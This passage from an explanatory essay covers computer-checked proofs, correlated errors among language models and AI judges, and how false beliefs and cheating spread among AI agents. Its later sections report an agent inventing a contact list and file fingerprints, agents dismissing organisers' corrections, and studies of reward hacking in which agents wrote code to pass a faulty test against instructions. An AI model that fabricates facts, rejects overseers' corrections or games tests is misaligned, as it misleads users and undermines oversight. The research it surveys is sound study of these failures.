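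De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that traditional proofs often have gaps, depend on unstated background knowledge and contain small mistakes. Such proofs are usually said to be trustworthy because someone could, with enough work, expand them into complete formal proofs. By that standard, the Lean code is closer to the ideal than proofs published in journals. They conclude that mathematicians may need a new ideal.

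Part of this is a dispute over the word "proof". If mathematicians refused to call the Lean code a proof, it would still leave no reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true. The contrast with trust is also less sharp than it looks, since De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on one another outside their own specialities. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the checkers, which means trusting a program but not another person's judgement. De Toffoli and Duede's point about ideas is much stronger. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nearly everyone had expected it to be true, so mathematicians mostly wanted to learn why.

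Tao is more concerned with what mathematicians reward than with what counts as a proof. He gave his view at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, four months before Alpöge's announcement. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. In the past these went together. Solving a hard problem usually meant inventing a technique, which others then learned and taught, so it made sense to give most of the credit to whoever solved it first. If AI can find proofs without producing the rest, counting solved problems no longer measures progress in understanding.

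He would therefore give less credit for finding proofs and more for explaining, refereeing and absorbing them. He also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. On this view, a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Good AI prose might not be enough for understanding a proof, because it can make the difficult steps read as smoothly as the routine ones. Tao recalls that struggling through the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers as a young man helped him understand how Bourgain thought.

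Alpöge's announcement would have failed Tao's test, and several mathematicians criticised it on similar grounds. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called releasing a proof without fully understanding it "frankly completely outrageous". But early release let other people check the proof, shorten it by more than 99 per cent and begin to explain it within two weeks, an advantage that would be lost under the rule. Alpöge might have needed months to do the same work alone. The drawback is that the explaining falls to people who did not choose to do it. That works for the most famous problem in mathematics, but fewer people would volunteer for the hundreds of lesser results that AI companies now publish.

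Others value knowing that the hypothesis is true, whether or not anyone can explain why. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* takes this view, though its author is uneasy about the future of the field. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and all of those now stand without that assumption. The MIT lecturers point out that anyone can build on a result in a Lean library without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they apply it correctly. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. He compared the proof to a volume that Alpöge had found in a library of every possible book, and wrote that "now the work on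 RH can begin."

These positions are easier to combine than the argument in the press suggests. Certainty about the hypothesis is worth having, and it keeps people from spending years trying to explain something false. But a verified proof gives people only part of what they usually mean by understanding. They can use the result, but they cannot yet fully explain it or tell which of the proof's ideas would work on another problem.

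### Why few other questions have such a checker

On the Riemann hypothesis, errors that people share could enter almost only through the wording of the statement, which many people checked. The risk was mostly limited to the wording because in mathematics, unlike in most subjects, everything relevant to the answer follows from definitions and axioms that the people asking have already agreed on.

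Someone could use Lean to prove that a new tax would reduce employment by assuming that every tax of a certain kind does so and that this tax is of that kind. Lean would accept the conclusion at once and list both assumptions beneath it. But the proof would not strengthen the case against the tax, because the whole dispute is about the first assumption, which only evidence can settle. People would also have to agree on how to state the claim, including which jobs to count, over how many years, and compared with what.

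Formal checkers work on some practical problems. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta mentions engineers who use them to confirm that chip designs work, and French researchers who have caught bugs in software that calculates family benefits. In such cases a checker can show that a program follows its written rules, but, as in the twin-prime problem, a person has to decide whether those rules capture what the law intended.

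Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a similar point about physics, where experiments decide between equally consistent theories. Quick, cheap experiments can do part of a checker's job, but many important questions have neither a formal checker nor a quick experiment. On those questions, people who cannot follow a machine's reasoning can rely only on its reputation and perhaps on its agreement with other machines.

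## Why machines that agree can be wrong together

Suppose five AI systems from five companies give the same answer to a question whose answer nobody can check. How much their agreement tells us depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each system is right on 90 per cent of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, all five are right 59 per cent of the time and all five are wrong once in 100,000 questions, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly correct. Now suppose 5 per cent of questions mislead all five at once, perhaps because their training texts repeat the same false claims. On the other questions they err independently, just often enough to keep each system at 90 per cent overall. A unanimous answer is then wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time, only a little better than the 10 per cent error rate of a single system.

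Shulman hopes that rival political camps could train their own AIs and trust whatever those AIs agree on. That requires the AIs' errors to be close to independent, and researchers have now measured how far real models fall short of this.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

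| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options, and two students who both miss a question will often pick the same one. Some of the agreement among models therefore comes from the questions and would appear among people too.

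When models choose the same wrong option, a majority vote can fail whatever the reason for their agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

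Shared errors can also do harm when nobody combines the answers. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. The firms were all filling the same job, so some of those applicants were unsuitable, and good judges would also have rejected them. But if one model underrated an applicant, the others were likely to do so too.

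### Where the shared errors come from

The most obvious cause is shared training text. Two perfect predictors that learned from the same texts would give the same probabilities, whoever built them. This may help explain why, in Kim and colleagues' study, the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when different companies had built them. A weak model makes many mistakes of its own, such as misreading a question. Better training can remove those, but it leaves the mistakes in the texts.

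Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for how often two models would agree given their accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, but it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

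That last finding points to similar methods as a second cause. Most developers build models on related designs and then train them on human approval, which may teach them the same habits. Kim and colleagues found more matching errors between models from the same company or with the same basic design. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different design may not be enough to restore variety.

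Models also learn from one another. If a company has an existing model answer a million questions and trains a new model on the answers, the new model learns the mistakes too. Two companies that use the same teacher model will then share errors even if they have no human text in common. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened. In the Helm collection, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

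Nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes to the errors that models share. The remedy depends on the answer, because a company can stop training on the output of a rival's model much more easily than it can find another source of data as large as the internet.

### Three models and 568 forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for shared forecasting errors. Each model was given 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus that had been settled between 2019 and 2025, with some background, and returned a probability for each. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of the three pairs of models had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Spiro describes the models as "a single oracle with noise". By the formula for averaging correlated judges, three such models are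 equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

The figure is less damning than it looks, because forecasters who have nothing in common also get correlated errors on this measure. Take a set of events that each have a true chance of 70 per cent. Two forecasters each toss their own coin to decide whether to say 45 or 95 per cent. Their mistakes have no connection, but when an event does not happen both forecasts are too high, and when it happens both are too low. The variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and both forecasters share it. The variance of each one's coin-tossing is 0.25² = 0.0625. The correlation between their errors is therefore

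0.21 / (0.21 + 0.0625) = 0.77

which is exactly Spiro's average. Better forecasters would score higher still. If their independent slips were only 10 points, the correlation would be 0.95. This also means that the number will tend to rise as AI forecasters improve, whether or not they share more of their mistakes.

A human baseline is therefore essential. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, but that range comes from earlier research in which people answered different questions. Other human forecasters look much more like the models. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses a survey that has asked professional forecasters about the American economy since 1968. It estimates that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Economists read much of the same information,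 and a recession surprises most of them together. Averaging five growth forecasts cut the expected squared error by only 13 to 16 per cent, and averaging fifteen did little better.

Spiro's data give a rough limit on how much of the 0.77 correlation comes from surprise. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, so the part of the outcome that nobody could foresee contributed at most about that much to the variance of the models' errors. That variance averaged about 0.16 after removing each model's constant bias, so surprise alone could produce a correlation of at most about 0.5. If the models had not already seen the outcomes in training, the rest must come from mistakes that they shared and the crowd avoided. Spiro removed the 27 per cent of questions where the models seemed likely to have seen the outcome, and the correlation barely changed.

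Some of those mistakes probably came from shared ignorance. The crowd could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models had only the question, its background and what they had learned in training. But the models also shared a systematic bias, as all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The 0.77 doesn't reflect this bias, because constant offsets don't affect a correlation.

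### Whether the errors passed between models and people

Spiro's second study tested whether people had picked up the models' errors. It used 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast from before November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20.

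However, moving towards the models also meant moving towards the truth. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 40 per cent, the models' forecast is 70 and the event later happens. People who move to 50 may have copied a model or may have read the news. Spiro separated the two explanations with a regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other fixed. Movement towards the truth explained the shift, and the additional effect of the models was too small to distinguish from zero.

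This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. If they had an effect of the size Spiro estimated, a study this small would have detected it only 23 per cent of the time. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most people, and the second measurement came only two months after the launch, when few of them can have relied much on ChatGPT. We can infer little from this result about people who use far better systems every day.

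The third study compared the models' bias on each subject with the crowd's bias before ChatGPT existed. A positive bias means forecasts were too high on average.

| Subject | Models' bias | Human bias before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Society | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | +0.249 | +0.250 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text, and fears that the models will entrench those biases. Someone with a mistaken view may hear a different opinion from a colleague, but a model that learned from the same sources may confirm the mistake.

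That would fit everything else known about how models learn, but the evidence covers only five subjects. The correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the human figure for technology comes from only 16 questions. If several inventions that everyone expected happened to arrive late, people and models would both look overconfident about technology even if neither had learned it from the other. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's launch, when the correlation was −0.28, but chance could easily have produced that change too.

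### When every model fails at once

A majority vote can fail even when some of the models are right, but when every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) derives a limit from this. If all the models in a pool fail on a share beta of the questions, any system that outputs one of their answers can be right on at most 1 − beta of the questions. The limit applies to a majority vote, a program that picks the best model for each question, and a chain that passes hard questions from a cheap model to a stronger one. It does not apply to a system that writes a new answer or averages several numbers into one that no model gave.

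Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems with written answers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted. Beta, the share of problems that every model failed, was therefore 0.052, and choosing among the models' answers could get at most 94.8 per cent right. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent.

Chen tested whether this could be predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. Putting the correlation for every pair into a standard statistical model gave a beta of 0.023, or about eight problems instead of 17. The gap grew with the number of models. To see how this can happen, suppose that 5 per cent of problems defeat every model, and that on the rest each model fails 20 per cent of the time, independently. Two models both fail on 8.8 per cent of problems and five models all fail on 5.03 per cent, but adding more models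 after that makes almost no difference. The statistical model doesn't allow for problems that defeat every model, so its prediction keeps falling towards zero.

Seventeen problems is a small sample, so beta could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Any wrong answer keys would inflate it, because models that solved those problems would be marked wrong. Chen also left out versions of models built to reason at length, so some of the 17 problems may have been easy for other systems at the time. But the pattern appeared again in programming, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 hard problems, even though Chen had kept only problems with a known solution that passed the tests.

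None of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science stumped all the models. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, 18 models all failed on 10 of the 79 questions that could be fully marked. Multiple choice hides shared ignorance because if 18 models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Ministers and doctors seldom receive a list of options that includes the right one, so the written version is the better guide to their situation.

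### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

Chen also proves that no amount of information about pairs can reveal beta. Three models are enough to show it. Divide a set of yes/no questions into four equal groups, and compare two pools of models, each containing a model X, a model Y and a model Z:

| Questions | Wrong in pool A | Wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | nobody | X, Y and Z |
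| Second quarter | X and Y | X |
| Third quarter | X and Z | Y |
| Last quarter | Y and Z | Z |

In both pools, each model is wrong on half the questions. Any two models in the same pool are both wrong on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every pair has an error correlation of zero. A researcher who compared the models only in pairs could not tell the pools apart. But the three models in pool A are never all wrong on the same question, while those in pool B are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

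The majority is also right on 75 per cent of the questions in pool B but only 25 per cent in pool A. At least one model in pool A always has the right answer, but whenever any model is wrong, two are wrong together and outvote the third. The formula for averages still holds, because the variance of an average depends only on pairs. But low correlation between pairs doesn't guarantee that the majority will usually be right, or that the models will rarely all be wrong at once.

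To find out how often a group of models is wrong together, someone has to test them on questions with known answers and count the shared errors, because the rate can't be inferred from how often the models agree.

Repeating the question does not help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models repeatedly on 46 hard science questions. When both families gave the same wrong answer, each model repeated that answer consistently, and on six of the 46 questions all four models were wrong. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that a wrong answer can look stable and widely supported.

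### Machines that mark other machines

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another, because people are slow, expensive and sometimes unable to follow the work. A judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would have given. It therefore accepts mistakes it would also have made and rejects correct answers it would have missed.

Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and it marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The judge would also get 15 of those 40 wrong, nine of them with the same wrong answer. Both are right on 55 questions, so the judge awards 55 + 9 = 64 marks, four too many. A stronger model gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The judge would get eight of those 10 wrong, five of them with the same wrong answer, and both are right on 78. The judge therefore awards 78 + 5 = 83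 marks, seven too few, and misses five of the model's 10 mistakes.

When Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger model from Meta 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and Meta's model 51 per cent.

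Using a judge from another company removes only the most obvious part of this bias. If models' mistakes keep becoming more similar, judges will also get worse at catching errors just as people come to depend on them more. A panel of judges has the same weakness, and its verdict can depend heavily on how many judges must accept an answer. When Chen had five models mark the written science answers, a majority rule gave a beta of 0.127. Requiring all five to accept an answer raised it to 0.241, and requiring only one lowered it to 0.038.

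Shulman's plan to have a trusted weak AI cross-examine a stronger one therefore depends on the weak AI being both honest and able to catch things the stronger one misses. There is some evidence that such differences are valuable. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples for larger ones to learn from, across 15 language tasks. The training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the small teachers' 79.2. The larger models tended to gain most on tasks where teacher and student had made different mistakes.

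### Which remedies hold up

Adding more models helps only if they fail on different questions and are about equally good. Chen tested every three-model vote that could be formed from 15 models. On average, the vote was less accurate than its best member, by 2 percentage points on an easy set of questions and 10 on a hard one, because weaker models outvoted a strong one. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three different models did better than three attempts by the best one, by an average of 2.7 points. Programs designed to pick the right model for each question gained almost nothing, because it was hard to predict from a question's wording which model would get it right.

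Someone with a record of past answers can do better than a plain vote. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about events on a prediction market and trained a simple program to weight their forecasts. The program tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. Nine of the 15 received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. On 94 questions settled after the models' training ended, the combination had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, so the combination was much better than the average but barely better than that. Bettors on the market were still far more accurate, even when Douven used their prices from the date each model's training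 data ended.

People can supply some of the missing variety. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the price on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. A 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, reports that discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model. Both results suggest keeping some forecasters, human or machine, who work from different information, even when they are not the most accurate.

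Checks from outside the pool are more dependable because they do not require the models to differ. Lean rejects an invalid proof however many models believe it, and an election result can show that a unanimous forecast was wrong. Where such checks are impractical to run on everything, a sample can still show how large the problem is. If a pool fails together on 5 per cent of questions, carefully investigating 300 of them should turn up about 15 such failures. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend testing each judge against known answers for every model it marks.

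The investigators must be able to find the truth in some way the models can't. Otherwise they will mark shared mistakes as correct, as biologists in 1950 would have done with the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes.

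## How false beliefs spread among AI agents

Models trained on the same text can share an error before they exchange any messages. An error can also start with one agent and spread to others through what they write to each other. This spread matters more as companies put agents to work in teams, because the agents read and build on each other's work.

### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a long-running demonstration by AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory file, and the agents share a group chat. In the spring of 2025, four agents running on different models set out to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people.

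According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, four AI agents had begun inviting guests when one of them, OpenAI's o3, told the others about a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up. It asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days looking for the missing contacts, although several people told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 finally tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox, and produced a list of the agents themselves and the Village's helpdesk.

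By then o3's message, a file with the right name, and entries in the agents' notes all seemed to support the list, but they all came from the same fabrication. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that an AI model summarised, o3 even reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there. An organiser told the agents that one of them had probably made up some missing sign-ups and that they had all then saved the claim to memory.

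Nobody checked partly because of how the agents' memory works. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each agent updates its memory file after 40 actions and condenses the file when it grows too long. This tends to preserve conclusions without the doubts about them. A note such as "o3 mentioned a list, which I have not seen" can shrink to "we have a list of 93 contacts", and the next day the agent treats that as fact. A failed search does not correct the note, because an agent that is sure a file exists will conclude that it looked in the wrong folder.

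Agents can also trust their shared record over the people who run the system. Kozobarich describes a group that spent a day looking for a document it had invented, then mistook the organisers' correction for gaslighting, an attempt to make the agents doubt their own memories. Their logs showed that they had searched for the document and discussed it, but this didn't prove that it existed.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky attributes the spread of the contact list to "sycophantic agreement" and says it took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. The organisers eventually removed o3 after it had spent months spreading invented information. Newer models that joined later in 2025 made up less and stayed on task longer. Tekofsky warns against generalising, because the Village can show that a behaviour occurs but not how often.

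### How a group settles on a word

Controlled experiments can separate what a model does alone from what interaction adds. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used a naming game, which researchers had already played with human volunteers. It works like this:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a group.
2. Each agent chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without seeing the other's choice.
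3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent learns what the other chose and remembers its last five rounds.
5. The program picks another pair, and the game continues until almost every pair agrees.

The instructions don't mention the rest of the group, so any common choice emerges from interactions between pairs of agents. Flint and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words. To study large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. The simulations closely matched games that the models played directly.

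In groups of 24 agents, interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. Agents had a slight initial preference between "American" and "Mexican", and interaction made it stronger. They had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups usually settled on "African". They initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups usually settled on "gay". The result also depended on the model. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

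Agents respond to what they remember, so a group can acquire a preference that its members lack. Suppose a model picks each of two words half the time when it has no memories, but picks "her" 55 per cent of the time after seeing both words equally often. A test of its first choice would find no bias, but nearly every choice in the game comes after the first and is slightly biased towards "her".

Larger groups made the outcome more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and every time with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group they even out and the steady push toward one option wins. The size at which the outcome became fixed ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall",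 to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A few large groups of Llama agents never settled.

Neither word in a pair is right, so the game shows how a group comes to agree, but not that it comes to believe something false. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, and the models are much older than those in use in late 2026. Still, a test of a single agent, or a team of five, could miss a bias that appears only in a team of 500.

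### How a group can stay where it was pushed

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions instead of words. They took nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, typically with 50 agents in a group. A program repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others thought and asked which side it supported. Let m be the first opinion's lead, which is 1 if everyone holds it, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if nobody holds it. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed the formula

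P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, each agent chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time, so most of the group will usually come to hold it. But if only 3.5 per cent of the group hold that opinion, m is −0.93 and the chance of choosing it is also 3.5 per cent, so the share tends to stay the same. The group can therefore keep the second opinion for a very long time, even though most of its members would reject it on their own. If h is 0.3 instead, the agents' own preference is strong enough to bring the group back to the first opinion.

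For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. The share was about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. The researchers also added agents that never changed their minds. On one question about gender, 35 such agents made a group of 50 switch to the opposite opinion, and the group kept that opinion after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 made no lasting difference. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that small numbers of manipulative agents can shift a group permanently, although 35 is not a small number relative to a group of 50.

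### Shared false memories

These agents were choosing words and opinions, which have no correct answers. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested whether a group can persuade a model to abandon a fact it knows. They used 4,838 multiple-choice questions and 13 models. Each model first answered alone, then joined a conversation in which the other agents argued for the same wrong answer and supported it with false evidence.

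In some conversations, the others all agreed with one another. In other conversations, each had a role: one stated the false answer, another added convincing details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubts before agreeing. To test whether the error lasted, the researchers had the model condense the conversation into a short summary and answer again later using only that summary, much as the Village's agents rely on their notes.

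The table gives the share of questions that a model had answered correctly alone and then got wrong.

| Model | After simple agreement | After agents with roles | Later, from a summary of the simple agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 31% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 56% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 69% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 99% | 85% |

GPT-5 switched to the group's answer fairly often but mostly recovered, while the small Llama model got worse when it had only its summary. Size alone did not protect a model, since the largest Qwen model did about as badly as the smallest. The study's figures for summaries of the conversations with roles are hard to use because GPT-5 supposedly lost under 2 per cent of its correct answers, yet its reported error rate rose from 18 per cent alone to 39 per cent afterwards.

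Adding agents increased their influence only up to a point. When they simply agreed, the effect levelled off at about seven agents. When they had roles, it peaked at six, and with nine or more the model made fewer mistakes than it had alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that such a large, well-coordinated group looks like a conspiracy and makes the model more careful.

Several defences worked. Telling GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and change it only for a good reason cut its losses from 46 to 18 per cent when the other agents simply agreed on a wrong answer. Further training also helped, but only when it included examples of good advice. A Llama model trained solely to resist false stories abandoned 38.5 per cent of its correct answers when the other agents supported them. Adding examples in which the others were right reduced this to about 1 per cent and kept most of the resistance.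 On average, the defences removed 74 per cent of the effect. The test was harsher than most real teamwork, because all the other agents were trying to mislead the model.

### When one agent is honestly mistaken

In the Village nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied that situation by giving a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared the debate with a majority vote among three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of answers exposed to the passage.

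When one agent had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than voting. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the mistaken agent persuaded some of its partners, who would have outvoted it in a vote. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate did up to 24 points better than voting. But a team in which everyone had read it still did 16 to 45 points worse than a single agent that had not.

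The mistaken agents were no more persuasive than other agents that disagreed with the group. They had more influence because they disagreed more often and because speaking last made an agent more influential. The others adopted a mistaken agent's answer in at most 17 per cent of cases when it spoke first, and in 24 to 62 per cent when it spoke last. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable improved accuracy by up to 18 points when the agents voted, and did no measurable harm when the information was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote did not help, because the others had already settled on their answers.

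### When debate among agents helps

Developers often have agents debate, hoping they will correct one another, and the results depend heavily on what makes an agent change its mind. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories. In one, agents treat each other's answers as evidence about the question, and debate can do better than a vote. In the other, agents drift towards their neighbours' answers, and debate does not make them more likely to be right.

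Suppose three agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently. A majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and all three are wrong 6.4 per cent of the time. If they instead talk until they agree, with each agent copying the answer of another chosen at random, the group loses the gain from voting. It ends up right 60 per cent of the time and unanimously wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the agents could always recognise a correct answer when one of them offered it, the group would be right 93.6 per cent of the time.

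How real agents behave depends on the question. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) uses a distinction from research on human groups. A single correct member can persuade the rest when the answer can be demonstrated, but on matters of judgement the majority tends to win whether or not it is right.

In measurements with small models, the spread of beliefs mostly looks more like copying. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debates among three copies of a model with the same three copies reconsidering their answers separately. Debate was only about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers, and it raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with separate reconsideration. As a debate went on, the three copies came close to counting as one independent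 opinion. In one of the models, 65 per cent of the answers that changed during debate were already settled before the agent had written any reasoning of its own, compared with 22 per cent when it reconsidered alone. The argument in such a transcript may therefore be a justification written after the agent had already changed its answer in response to the others.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten copies of a small model adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time. The teams were no more accurate than copies that each checked their own work, and they produced two to three times as much text.

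Other studies find gains from debate under particular conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) obtained better results than voting on six sets of questions by starting with more varied answers, which were more likely to include a correct one, and by having agents state how confident they were. The confidence must be accurate, since an agent that is sure of a mistake would mislead the others. Dividing the work can help too. In the legal problems of *L-MAD* (2026), a single agent often focused on the main clause and missed an exception that a group was more likely to find. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also found that debate generally beat a single agent, although the model Pixtral did worse debating with copies of itself than alone on two of the three tests. Beating one agent is easier than beating a vote among several, so these last gains may partly come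 from having more attempts.

Disagreement among agents is a useful warning that their answer may be wrong. In *L-MAD*, mid-range models were right about 70 per cent of the time when their votes were unanimous and 48 per cent when they split. Agents that discuss a question until they all agree lose this warning. Recording each agent's answer before the discussion would preserve it and show which questions most need a person's attention.

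### Cheating spreads too

Agents learn behavior as well as beliefs from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests. An agent could honestly submit code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

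When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Many cited the earlier acceptance as their reason, so they seem to have wrongly concluded that cheating was allowed. A single sentence in the instructions could have a similar effect. When it said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated.

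Rejecting cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. They had seen in the record a method that passed the test, which no honest solution could do. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted, when 20 per cent of agents cheated, than afterwards, when 82 per cent did.

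Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours and the record did not show what had been accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

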